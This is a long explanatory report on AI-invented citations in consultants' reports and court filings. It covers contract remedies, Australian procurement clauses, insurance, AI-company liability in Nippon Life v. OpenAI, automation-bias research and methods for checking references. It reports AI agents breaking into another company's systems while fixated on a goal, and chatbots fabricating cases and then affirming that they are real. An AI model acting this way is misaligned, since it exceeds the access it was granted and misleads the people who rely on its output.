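That seems fairer. If the client knew about the false citations, or kept the lawyer on after learning of them, losing the case may be justified. Otherwise a judge can usually protect the other side by striking the brief, removing the lawyer and making them pay for the delay. Failla wrote that she had considered lesser penalties and that her court could "do no more" about Feldman. A new lawyer might at least have given Affable a chance to defend itself.

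## What do contracts make consultants, clients and AI companies answer for?

A client who receives a consultant's report with a false footnote has to rely on the contract, any professional rules that bind the consultant, and the law of negligence. No judge can fine the firm for the footnote, because the consultant doesn't sign a certificate to a court.

The contract usually matters most, since it describes the deliverable and the payments. In common-law countries, courts also generally treat contracts for professional advice as including a duty of reasonable care and skill, even if the contract doesn't state one. A competent researcher looks up the works they cite, so an invented source is good evidence that somebody breached this duty.

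Professional rules help less because management consultants, unlike accountants, mostly don't answer to a regulator. That is why the complaint about Deloitte's health plan for Newfoundland failed.

Negligence law can help people who have no contract with the consultant. They must show that the consultant owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss. If they lost only money, courts usually ask whether the adviser knew who would rely on the advice and why. A firm will rarely know this about someone who quotes a free report from its website.

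### What a client can demand

| Remedy | What the client generally has to show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding payment | The deliverable falls short of the contract | The client may have paid already |
| Refund | A contract term that provides for one, or a failure that left the work worthless | Most of the report may still be usable |
| Correction at the consultant's cost | The deliverable falls short of the contract | The consultant may just find new sources for old claims |
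| Damages | A breach, and a foreseeable loss that it caused | Few losses trace back to one footnote |
| Termination | A serious breach, or one that the contract lists as grounds | Little use after final delivery |
| Exclusion from future work | Poor performance or misconduct under the buyer's rules; no loss needed | Only a large buyer's exclusion hurts much |

Withholding payment is the client's simplest remedy because the consultant then has to argue for the money. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government User Guide* (2026) recommends tying payments to milestones, partly to give clients this kind of control. But a client can withhold only what it still owes. Australia's employment department had already paid Deloitte's last instalment, so it had to ask for the money back.

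Damages are meant to put the client where it would have been if the consultant had done the job properly. The cost of rechecking the references is easy to prove, but the cost of a bad decision is much harder. Suppose Newfoundland had paid retention bonuses on Deloitte's advice and wanted the money back. The province would have to show that it paid them because of the report, that honest research would have led to different advice, and that the bonuses were a waste.

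Australia's finance department does not need such proof to suspend or remove a firm from the panel, the government's list of approved advisory firms. It can do so if the firm breaches the panel's master agreement. An agency first has to try to resolve the problem with the firm, and if that fails, it reports the firm to the finance department. Government departments must buy nearly all their consulting through the panel, so a suspended firm would lose most of its new federal advisory work.

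### How caps limit recovery

Many contracts also limit what the client can recover. Kiley (2026), in *Rethinking Contracts in the AI Era*, a presentation for the Australian law firm HWL Ebsworth, explains that service agreements often cap liability at an amount based on the fees. Suppose an agency pays A$400,000 for a report, relies on an invented study in it and wastes A$3 million on a program. If the cap equals the contract's value, the agency can recover at most A$400,000.

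It might not get even that. A sample clause in the presentation also excludes "consequential loss", roughly the knock-on losses rather than the direct cost of bad work. The clause lifts the cap for fraud, dishonesty and willful misconduct, but a false citation that nobody noticed probably isn't any of these.

Kiley points out that AI can lower the cap, since a firm that needs fewer hours may charge a lower fee. He recommends higher caps or exceptions for failures specific to AI, including fabricated authorities. Consultants will presumably want more money for accepting that risk. On the Australian panel, the master agreement sets a default cap, and an agency can ask for a different one in its order.

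### Australia's terms

Australia's federal government has built up its terms in stages. Three of them came after the Deloitte story broke.

| Date | Term | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Significant-event clauses | Suppliers must report adverse findings and other serious problems |
| July 1, 2024 | Supplier Code of Conduct | Suppliers must meet minimum standards and actively prevent misconduct |
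| March 17, 2025 | Digital Transformation Agency's model clauses | Optional wording on suppliers' use of AI |
| November 2025 | Government AI plan | Panel suppliers must declare planned AI use and stay fully responsible |
| November 17, 2025 | New procurement rules | Buyers must consider a supplier's ethical conduct |
| December 2025 | Revised order template for the consulting panel | Agencies must permit or refuse AI |

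The significant-event clauses are compulsory. According to a February 2026 Department of Finance briefing, suppliers must tell the agency about adverse comments or findings by legal or professional bodies, and about other matters that could damage the government's reputation. Invented citations in a published government report could well qualify. But a firm can only report errors it knows about, and in the Deloitte case an outside academic found the errors first.

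The Code is also compulsory unless the head of an agency decides otherwise. A supplier that breaches it may have to take remedial action or may lose the contract. It's less clear that a false footnote is a breach, since the Code deals with ethics, governance and the treatment of workers. Carelessness isn't obviously unethical, though misleading the client about what caused the false footnote might be.

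The AI terms are more specific. The Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the government on technology, published its model clauses nearly three months after the employment department hired Deloitte. *Legal update no. 327* (2025), from the government lawyers at AGS who helped write the clauses, gives the example of a consultant who uses AI to prepare reports. The consultant must get the buyer's approval, check that the output is accurate and reliable, and keep detailed records. The buyer can also ban particular tools.

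In November 2025, the public service minister, Katy Gallagher, released a plan for AI in government. Under the plan, further contract clauses would keep consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they used generative AI, according to the Oberon Review, a local newspaper. Firms on the consulting panel would also have to declare any planned use of AI when they quoted for a job.

The Department of Finance put both ideas into the panel's paperwork. Its *Schedule 6* (2025), the template for ordering a piece of consulting work, requires an agency either to forbid AI altogether or to permit it within limits set out in a table. The table lists each tool, its purpose, how much the consultant will use it, the government data involved and the oversight. The consultant may not go beyond what the agency approved.

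If Deloitte's contract for the report had included a table of permitted AI uses, and the table had listed only the code analysis that the employment department approved, running the citations through ChatGPT would clearly have breached the contract, even if every reference had been correct. Without such a table, the department had to rely on professional standards and Deloitte's own policy.

The "fully responsible" clause probably changes less, because a consultant was already responsible for its own report. It mainly stops a firm from arguing that the client accepted the tool's mistakes by approving the tool.

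The template lets the agency end the contract immediately if a consultant uses a banned tool, such as anything made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. The AI terms give the agency no such right if a consultant uses an approved tool and never checks its output, although the master agreement's general remedies may still apply.

### Lawyers' objections

Mallesons' *The DTA’s Model AI Clauses*, an article by a law firm that advises agencies, supports telling the client about AI but warns against copying the clauses without thought. Its practical objections are mostly about cost and delay:

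- Approving each use of AI separately could slow down a large project, since even background research needs consent.
- Suppliers may pass on the cost of keeping detailed records.
- Suppliers must make sure that no subcontractor uses a banned tool, and may have no way to prove it.

The firm also doubts that quality checks can make an AI system's output reliable. It thinks a supplier can more realistically promise to check the output so that the finished product is accurate. That promise is also the better one for citations, because the client receives only the finished report.

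Another objection, more important for invented sources, is that the model clauses require the supplier to hand over its records only while it is still using AI on the job. Most false citations are discovered after delivery, when the client most needs to know which tool was used on which page. The text of the panel's template has no such time limit and requires the consultant to keep the records and provide them promptly if asked.

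Read literally, the template's option to forbid AI is one a consultant could hardly obey. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations, which covers an ordinary search engine. The Department of Finance also reminds agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive, which will push many of them toward permitting it.

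Neither the model clauses nor the template requires anyone to open a cited source. A consultant has to carry out "quality assurance checks", and Deloitte told the government that its staff had reviewed the AI's output. A client would then have to argue that the review wasn't good enough. Kiley suggests a stricter standard, that deliverables must contain no fabricated sources, however the consultant produced them. The client would then need to prove only that a source doesn't exist. The standard would also cover sources a consultant made up without AI.

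### Britain, Canada and the United States

British buyers ask about AI mostly when firms bid. A Cabinet Office policy note, first published in March 2024 and reissued in February 2025, includes optional questions they can ask about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender and whether it will use AI in the work.

Britain's exclusion rules may have more effect. The Procurement Act 2023, which has applied to most public buyers outside Scotland since February 2025, lets a buyer exclude a supplier whose earlier breach of a public contract led to termination, damages or a settlement. A firm that quietly repays part of its fee to settle a dispute over false citations could therefore be excluded from later bids.

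A White House memo of April 2025 told US federal agencies to consider requiring disclosure where a contractor might use AI unexpectedly. The government's older standard terms are probably more useful to an agency that has received a bad report, because they let it make the contractor redo the work at no extra cost if the services don't meet the contract, or reduce the price if redoing them won't fix the problem.

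Canada's standard federal terms for services similarly let the government reject deficient work and have it corrected at the contractor's expense. Since the Deloitte case, Newfoundland has gone further with its rules on declaring and auditing AI use. But the older American and Canadian terms apply however a mistake happened, so a client can use them without proving that a model invented anything.

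### What the client still has to check

An agency can't supervise every footnote without defeating the purpose of hiring an independent adviser. The Department of Finance's *Use of consultants* (2026) describes consulting as work in which the firm keeps control and develops its own views without the agency's direct supervision. But the agency still decides whether to accept the report and whether to publish it.

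Accepting a report doesn't necessarily end the client's rights, as Canada's federal terms state explicitly. If a contract doesn't address this, a client that accepts a report knowing it contains false citations will find it harder to complain later. Some courts can also reduce damages if the client's carelessness contributed to the loss. Deloitte's client checked the references only after publication, and a consultant in that position could argue that the client should have checked earlier. That argument looks weak if the client paid for expert research and had no reason to suspect a problem.

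Disclosing AI use makes it somewhat stronger, because a client that knows a model compiled the reference list has been warned and should probably check a sample of the references before publishing them. Disclosure doesn't move all the risk to the client, especially if the contract keeps the consultant fully responsible. To escape liability, the consultant would need a disclaimer, such as a term refusing to promise that the report is free of errors. Kiley advises clients to reject such terms.

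Clients sometimes try to pass such a disclaimer on to their own customers, but Kiley warns that consumer law and rules on unfair contract terms may prevent this. A government also cannot use its contract with a consultant as an answer to people affected by its policy. An agency that bases a decision on an invented study has to defend that decision in court itself, whoever supplied the study.

### Will insurance pay?

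Professional indemnity insurance covers claims from people who lost money by relying on a professional's advice. Firms on the Australian panel must carry at least A$2 million of cover per occurrence and A$10 million in total, unless an order specifies otherwise. A global firm could repay a consulting fee without insurance, but a three-person consultancy might not be able to pay a large claim, so its client has more reason to ask about the policy.

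A certificate showing A$2 million of cover doesn't prove that the policy would pay for an AI error. Kiley expects insurers to ask more about AI, attach conditions to its use or exclude it altogether. In 2025, the American insurer W. R. Berkley drew up wording that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI from several kinds of liability policy, including professional liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Those apply to general liability insurance, which mainly covers injuries and property damage, so they matter less for claims over bad advice.

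If a policy has a broad AI exclusion, the insurer might refuse a claim over one false citation because the consultant used a chatbot to format the bibliography. Kiley therefore recommends a contract term requiring that the policy apply to the services and that the consultant do nothing to jeopardize it. Even a good policy may not cover the most common remedy, a refund of the consultant's fees, because professional indemnity policies often exclude such refunds.

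### Can anyone make the AI company pay?

A consultant's client usually has no contract with the company whose model generated the fabricated source. The consultant may have one, but its terms are unlikely to help. In its December 2024 terms for individual users, OpenAI warned that output might be wrong, told users to check it before relying on it, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the user's payments over the past year. A large firm may negotiate better terms.

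Lawyers have also had little success blaming legal research products. In April 2026, a federal appeals court removed a court-appointed lawyer from a poor defendant's appeal and refused to pay him. He had admitted that CoCounsel, a research tool from Thomson Reuters, invented quotations and misrepresented what cases had decided. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) observe in *When the Tool Breaks* that Thomson Reuters had advertised the tool as reliable but faced no claim in any proceeding. They want the law changed so that product liability covers such companies, but the lawyer could still have checked the cases himself.

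Warnings have helped AI companies in court. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false account of a lawsuit, including an accusation that Walters had embezzled money. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned about errors. The journalist had not believed the account, which also made it hard for Walters to show harm.

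New EU rules won't help a business or government recover money it loses through a consultant's bad advice. From December 9, 2026, the rules will treat software as a product for which its maker can be liable, but only for injury, property damage and lost data suffered by individuals.

The American lawsuit closest to this question is *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in Chicago in March 2026. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim with the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. According to Nippon, she asked ChatGPT whether the lawyer had been gaslighting her, and its reply was that he had. She dismissed him and tried to reopen the case herself.

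ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports Nippon's claim that she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in that case with ChatGPT's help, then used it to start another lawsuit. Nippon also claims that at least one of her filings contained a fabricated citation.

Nippon argues that OpenAI interfered with the settlement, helped Dela Torre abuse the courts and practiced law without a license. It wants $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in Illinois, according to Best Law Firms' *Chatbots Open a Legal Can of Worms Over Liability, Ethics and Procedure*.

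In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss Nippon Life's lawsuit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) sets out both sides' arguments. OpenAI contends that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to help someone abuse a court. Nippon replies that it is suing the company, not the program, and that a company is responsible for its tools. Nippon also cites OpenAI's report on an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a program that merely predicts words.

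Kalish thinks Nippon may have chosen the wrong law. Illinois has banned corporations from providing legal services since 1917, but Nippon sued under an older statute written for unlicensed individuals. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, with no decision on OpenAI's motion.

A win for Nippon would not necessarily make AI companies liable for invented citations. The fabricated case is a small part of its complaint. Most of the alleged harm came from answering dozens of filings in a dispute it had already settled, and answering them would have cost about as much if every citation had been real. Nippon also never agreed to ChatGPT's terms of use. A consultant or lawyer who sued over a false reference would have accepted such terms, and would have to explain why they hadn't checked the reference.

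## Why did the people meant to check miss the errors?

When consultants are caught with fabricated citations, a spokesperson has mostly explained them in a sentence or two. Lawyers have to explain themselves to a judge who can punish them, so their accounts are more detailed. In September 2025, 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It* collected some of these accounts. The reporters used Charlotin's database to pull the records of dozens of American cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologized.

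### What lawyers told judges

Eleven of the explanations fall into five rough groups, although most of the lawyers gave more than one reason.

| Main reason | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Deadline | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief. Michigan lawyers lost their internet connection near midnight while preparing about 1,500 pages of exhibits. A South Carolina lawyer blamed haste. |
| Illness or bereavement | One New York lawyer had bouts of vertigo and confusion. Another had recently lost a spouse. |
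| Staff or hired help | A Florida lawyer handling an appeal for free hired a paralegal to help draft the brief. A Hawaii lawyer relied on a freelance attorney, and an Arizona lawyer on an experienced brief writer. |
| Trust in a tool | A Louisiana lawyer verified her cases with Westlaw's AI product, thinking it was reliable. A Washington, D.C., lawyer had never had a problem with the Lexis AI tool. |
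| Not knowing that anyone had used AI | A Texas lawyer who still uses a dictation phone said his law clerk had drafted the filing with AI without his knowledge. |

404 Media found that lawyers blamed their assistants most often. In seven of these eleven cases, somebody else had written the draft or supplied the citations. Four of those seven lawyers said they had read or edited the draft, but they had not properly checked the cases it cited. They had reviewed the document by reading its argument and had taken the sources on trust.

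These are pleas for leniency, and a lawyer whose penalty depends on bad faith has good reason to mention a deadline or an illness. Judges don't always believe these explanations. One lawyer denied using AI and said he had mistakenly uploaded a working draft from a computer that later malfunctioned. The justices were not convinced and referred him for discipline, according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge concluded that a lawyer had lied about why he needed more time to produce the supposed cases, according to the law firm Seyfarth.

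Even when the explanations are true, they don't show what caused the errors, because there is no comparison group. Many lawyers work to short deadlines, fall ill or lose relatives, and still look up the cases they cite. If 80% of the lawyers who filed invented cases were in a hurry, and so were 80% of those who filed sound briefs, hurry would not explain the errors. Fortune (2025) described the known cases as outliers among lawyers who use AI. That may well be right, but nobody has counted the briefs in which somebody caught a false citation before filing.

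A personal emergency is also a poor explanation for repeated errors. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the world's most prestigious and profitable law firms, advises OpenAI on using AI safely. On April 9, 2026, it filed an emergency motion asking the federal bankruptcy court in Manhattan to give its clients, three liquidators, temporary powers in the United States, including the power to demand documents. A court in the British Virgin Islands had appointed the liquidators to take control of companies in the Prince Group. American prosecutors accuse the group's chairman of running forced-labor compounds in Cambodia that stole billions of dollars through online scams.

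Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologized in a letter to the court signed by Andrew Dietderich, the partner who co-heads its restructuring practice. He wrote that the motion contained AI hallucinations and other errors, and took responsibility for them. The attached list of corrections has 42 entries, 21 of them for the motion itself.

The errors included wrong volume and page numbers and quotations that don't appear in the cited cases, according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These* (2026). For example, the motion gave the wrong volume, page and year for the 2016 decision *Soundview*, and attributed a sentence to it that the firm later replaced with a paraphrase. The letter doesn't say how many of the errors came from AI or whether any of the cases was wholly invented. Wilbur (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes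 to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*, thought some of the corrections replaced or removed authorities that an AI tool had made up.

The firm already had most of the rules that people recommend after such a mistake. Its lawyers must complete two training modules before they can use generative AI, and the firm tracks who has finished them. In the training, they are taught to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual requires them to independently check every answer and citation from an AI program. Dietderich wrote that nobody had followed these rules for the motion.

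The firm also has a general process for reviewing citations, which missed both the AI errors and others that appeared to be human slips. The letter doesn't say who reviewed the citations, how many people did so or how long they had. The case therefore shows that training and written rules are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about second readers, because a review that also misses ordinary mistakes may have been very thin or may hardly have happened.

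Dietderich told the judge that the firm's other filings in the case contained no AI-related errors. But one of the accompanying declarations cited two human rights reports with the right main titles and the wrong subtitles. Above the Law attributed the wrong subtitles to human error over citation style. A person could have made these mistakes, but GPTZero also found plausible but wrong titles throughout KPMG's withdrawn report.

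The opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. It had filed AI errors of its own the year before, and had later missed some in a filing by a firm it was working with, as the legal writer David Lat pointed out in a newsletter quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026). Its lawyers had much more reason to look for hallucinations in an opponent's motion than in their own side's filings, though they probably had no special talent for spotting them.

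Chief Judge Martin Glenn granted the corrected motion on April 23. His *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief* neither mentions the AI errors nor penalizes the firm. It relies on *Soundview*, citing the correct volume and page. Above the Law estimated that the errors cost the liquidators a couple of weeks, but that is hard to confirm because the judge also had to consider the opponents' other objections to the motion. In June the court gave the liquidators the full recognition they wanted, and Dietderich was still on the team in July, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

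### How well do people check a machine's work?

Joe Patrice, who wrote the Above the Law article, thinks lawyers check a draft less carefully once AI has done much of the work. Nobody seems to have tested this on legal briefs, but psychologists have studied the general problem for decades. They call it automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer that alerted them to most problems, but not all. When the computer missed a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, while students who had only the instruments responded correctly to the same problems 97% of the time.

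Professionals also miss errors in AI output. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who got unaltered advice. All 44 had recently taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output.

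Consultants did no better in a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The researchers gave Boston Consulting Group staff a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants working without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those who used GPT-4 and about 60% of those who used it after a short training session.

Experience offers some protection against accepting a wrong answer. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced were right in about 20% of cases and the most experienced in about 46%. Both groups were right in around 80% of cases when the suggestion was correct.

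Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 law students realistic legal tasks, some with AI and some without. Work done with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, and the students finished it faster. A general model without retrieval led to more hallucinations. So using AI doesn't inevitably fill a document with false citations, although these students knew that researchers would grade their work.

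Accountability also seems to help. In another cockpit experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants made fewer automation errors. Lawyers are accountable in this way when they sign a brief, so the missed citations suggest either that a signature is a weak reminder of that accountability or that many more errors would get through without it.

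Automation bias explains drafters' lapses better than reviewers'. The K&L Gates lawyers in *Lacey v. State Farm* didn't know that the outline they received came from AI, and the Texas lawyer with the dictation phone didn't know AI was involved either. They trusted a colleague, as people did before language models existed. Training lawyers to distrust AI won't help a reviewer who thinks a person did the research.

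### Does time pressure make people check less?

People generally do worse work when they have less time, and there is evidence that this applies to professional checkers too. McDaniel (1990) had staff auditors carry out audit procedures under different time limits. As the limits tightened, the auditors worked faster but less thoroughly.

It is less clear that time pressure makes people trust machines more. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Bad advice led them to abandon a correct first estimate in 7% of cases. They did not do this more often under time pressure, but the resulting errors seemed to be larger. The AI still improved the experts' results overall, which is partly why people come to rely on such tools.

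In Rieger and Manzey's (2022) first experiment, people searched X-rays of luggage for weapons. Halving the viewing time from 9 seconds to 4.5 made them less accurate, whether or not a computer advised them. Deadlines may therefore harm all checking, not just checks of AI output. That fits the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, where reviewers also missed human errors.

Looking at an X-ray for a few seconds is very different from spending an evening reviewing a legal brief. None of these studies measured whether people open the sources cited in a document they are about to sign, so they can only suggest explanations to test against the cases.

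### A reference looks like proof of reading

Even before AI, a page number in a citation was unreliable evidence that the writer had seen the page, though readers tend to assume the writer has. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) traced misprints in citations of a famous physics paper and found that most were copies of earlier misprints. They estimated that only about a fifth of the people citing a paper had read the original.

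Ding and colleagues (2025) gave people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more with citations, even randomly chosen ones, but those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. In another 2025 experiment, with 308 participants, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it supplied sources. Sources seem to protect readers who use them, but they also seem to give other readers false reassurance.

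The court cases fit this explanation well. LoDuca corrected the grammar of the *Mata* brief without opening its cases, and four of the lawyers in 404 Media's collection read or edited drafts in much the same way. The text of the invented decisions that the *Mata* lawyers later gave the judge was incomplete, but reading it should have raised serious doubts. Some decisions named judges who didn't sit on the courts that had supposedly issued them, according to Seyfarth.

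The cases show that people didn't check the citations, but not why. A reviewer may find a page full of citations reassuring, or may think checking them is somebody else's job.

### Everyone assumes someone else has checked

A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers relax. In a study by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), 42 people inspected images of circuit boards for defects, and half of them believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. By the final stage, that half found 3.3 of the 5 defects on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone. Both groups spent about the same time on the task, so those working with the robot apparently paid less attention.

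Two people don't necessarily catch more errors than one. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit were as likely as people working alone to miss problems the computer hadn't flagged. Warning people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no more likely to notice what the computer had missed.

The clearest court case of this kind is *Lacey*, in which the research passed between two firms. The Arizona lawyer told the court that her office had relied on the brief writer's "professionalism and prior performance". In Wilbur's account of the Canadian case *Reddy v. Saroya*, an outside contractor drafted the court document, and the lawyer who filed it had to answer for the false citations. According to a related headline, this lawyer had banned AI at his firm, so the ban evidently didn't stop the contractor.

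Misplaced trust in colleagues can't explain most of the known American cases, though, because they involve solo lawyers or people representing themselves. Some of them hire help or have a friend read a draft, but many have only the tool to rely on and no second reader to catch its errors.

In large organizations, a document may pass through several stages of review without anyone checking its sources. South Africa's draft AI policy passed through a department, a minister and the Cabinet, and Deloitte's Australian report passed through the firm and its client. The public records don't show that anyone at a later stage in either case asked whether someone had opened the sources. The people involved may have assumed that someone had, or may never have thought about it.

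### References come last

Writers often leave the reference list until the text is settled, when the deadline is close and everyone is tired of the document. Staff ran the citations in Deloitte's Australian report through AI at the end of the review. Late changes have also led to errors in court filings. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a partner added ChatGPT's citations to a colleague's drafts. The lawyer in *Noland* used ChatGPT to polish a brief and didn't reread it. The Washington lawyer in 404 Media's collection ran a brief through editing software and said he hadn't realized that it contained added quotations and a nonexistent case.

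In these cases, even a careful check of the earlier draft would have missed any errors the late edit introduced. The problem is checking before the final edit as much as it is a lack of time, so it could happen to someone who is weeks ahead of schedule.

But in most of the other court cases with a known history, the false citations came in at the start. Lawyers build arguments on precedents, so they look for cases before they write. ChatGPT supplied the research for the *Mata* brief, and the outline in *Lacey* contained false citations before K&L Gates had drafted anything. Those lawyers could have checked at several later points. Leaving references until last therefore explains the errors in reports better than those in briefs, and even for reports the good evidence comes mainly from Deloitte.

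### Checking uses up the time saved

Suppose a lawyer uses AI to draft a brief that cites 25 cases. Looking up each one might take two minutes, or 50 minutes in all. Reading the relevant part of each might take 15 minutes, which adds more than six hours. If the AI saved a day of work, a full check would use up most of that time. The legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj argued in 2025 that the need to verify often leaves lawyers with little net benefit from AI.

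The experiment by Schwarcz and colleagues suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for tools that retrieve real cases. The students using Vincent AI saved time without producing noticeably more hallucinations. But the time needed for checking depends on the task. A lawyer who already knows the leading cases in a field can verify a brief about them quickly, while the Florida lawyer who had never specialized in appeals would have needed much longer.

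A busy person could easily skip reading 25 decisions, and so miss that one of them, though real, doesn't support the argument. Lack of time is a poor excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist, because searching for its name often takes a minute or two. Many of the people who missed invented sources probably never considered how long a check would take, because they didn't suspect that a source might be fake.

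### What the cases show about deadlines

A few records show time pressure. The Indiana lawyer had three days for his brief, although his busy schedule was also to blame. The Delaware local counsel in the case Law360 reported received the brief at the last minute. Deloitte and its Australian client allowed three days for final comments and edits, although at least one citation to an invented book predated that period.

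Other people had time and still missed the errors. K&L Gates filed a second faulty brief after the judge questioned two cases cited in the first. Feldman cited another nonexistent case about two months after an opposing lawyer warned him. Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador came out more than two years after the province hired the firm.

The Sullivan & Cromwell motion may have been rushed, but nothing on the public record establishes that. It was an emergency motion, and the liquidators' authority was due to expire about a week later unless the foreign court extended it. However, they had held that authority for three months, and their lawyers said they had been waiting for licenses. Dietderich doesn't blame the deadline in his letter.

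These errors can thus happen without deadline pressure, and nobody has shown how much deadlines add to the risk. They plausibly add a good deal, since hurried auditors do less thorough work and small law offices have few people to share the work. Researchers could test this directly, because American courts log when each brief was due and when it arrived. They could check the citations in a random sample of briefs and compare those filed in the last hours before the deadline with those filed days early. They would have to account for disorganized lawyers, who probably both file late and check less. Cases in which a judge changed the deadline for reasons unrelated to the lawyers would be especially useful, because the lawyers' habits did not determine how much time they had.

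## Which checks catch invented sources, and what do they miss?

The existence check and the support check find different errors, so anyone who skips one to save time risks missing the errors it would have found.

### Checking an academic article

The existence check uses the details in the reference:

1. If the reference has a DOI, a permanent identifier that leads to the article's web page, open it and compare the title there with the one in the reference.
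2. Search for the exact title in an index of scholarly papers, such as Google Scholar or Crossref.
3. Compare the authors, journal, year and volume with the record.
4. If the search finds nothing, try a second index, then the contents page of the journal issue that the reference names.

Checking the journal issue named in the citation matters because every index lacks some real papers. If the article isn't in that issue either, the reference is invented or at least wrong. For a book or report that no index covers, the publisher or supposed author can usually confirm whether it exists.

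This check finds invented works and wrong details, but small differences are easy to overlook. In *HALLMARK*, a test of citation checkers, almost every language model had the most trouble catching titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, and real papers credited to other people.

For the support check, a reviewer opens the article, finds the relevant passage and checks whether it makes the same claim, about the same people or places, and just as strongly. The reviewer also searches for any quoted words. This check would have exposed Accenture's claim about cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador, which cited a study of Africa.

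### Checking a court case

An American citation such as "995 F.2d 348" gives a volume, a series of law reports and a first page.

1. Enter the citation in a case-law database. CourtListener is free, while Westlaw and Lexis charge.
2. Compare the name, court and year. A model tested by Liu and colleagues gave this citation for *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but it belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*
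3. If nothing comes up, search by name and try another database.
4. Search the decision for any quoted words, and turn to the cited page.
5. Read enough to see that the court itself decided the point, and that the passage isn't a party's argument or a judge's dissent.
6. Look for later decisions that overruled it. CourtListener doesn't provide this information.

The first three steps are the existence check, and the rest are the support check. Even a reader who opens the source can be misled by reading too little of it. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. An answer of "yes" could cite a real rule that gives 30 days, but the next paragraph of that rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who trusted the answer might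 give up on day 35 with 25 days left.

### Asking the chatbot

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real, and it said it was. Charlotin notes that the copies of the decisions ChatGPT later wrote for him contained more false citations.

When a chatbot checks its own reference without looking it up, the check is not independent, because the same learned patterns produce both answers. *HALLMARK* shows how unreliable such checks can be, although the models it tested had mostly not written the references they judged. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 48% of the false references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91%, but also rejected 70% of the real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better, catching 92% and rejecting 16%. Some models were especially likely to reject real papers published after their training ended. GPT-5.1 rejected 41% of the real papers in the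 main test and 76% of those from 2024 and 2025.

A chatbot that searches the web can help if it gives a link, because the user can then open the page. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that uses a model only to split a reference into parts such as title and authors, and then looks those up in an index. Courts in New South Wales let people use AI to help verify citations, but not as the only check, according to the District Court of New South Wales' *Generative AI Practice Note* (2024).

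### What a sample can find

Suppose a consultant's report has 140 references and each takes five minutes to check fully. Checking them all would take 11 hours 40 minutes. A reviewer instead checks a random sample of 20, which takes 1 hour 40 minutes.

If 10 of the 140 are false, the first reference drawn has a 130 in 140 chance of being sound. If it is, 129 of the remaining 139 are sound, and so on. The chance that all 20 are sound is:

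130/140 × 129/139 × … × 111/121 ≈ 0.20

The sample therefore misses every false reference about 20% of the time. If only 3 are false, the calculation becomes:

137/140 × 136/139 × … × 118/121 ≈ 0.63

Now the reviewer finds nothing wrong about 63% of the time. Sampling usually reveals widespread fabrication but often misses isolated cases.

Checking a random sample of references would probably have worked on Deloitte's Australian report, where the client's staff could not find the works cited in around 20 of about 140 references. A random sample of 20 would have included at least one of these about 96% of the time.

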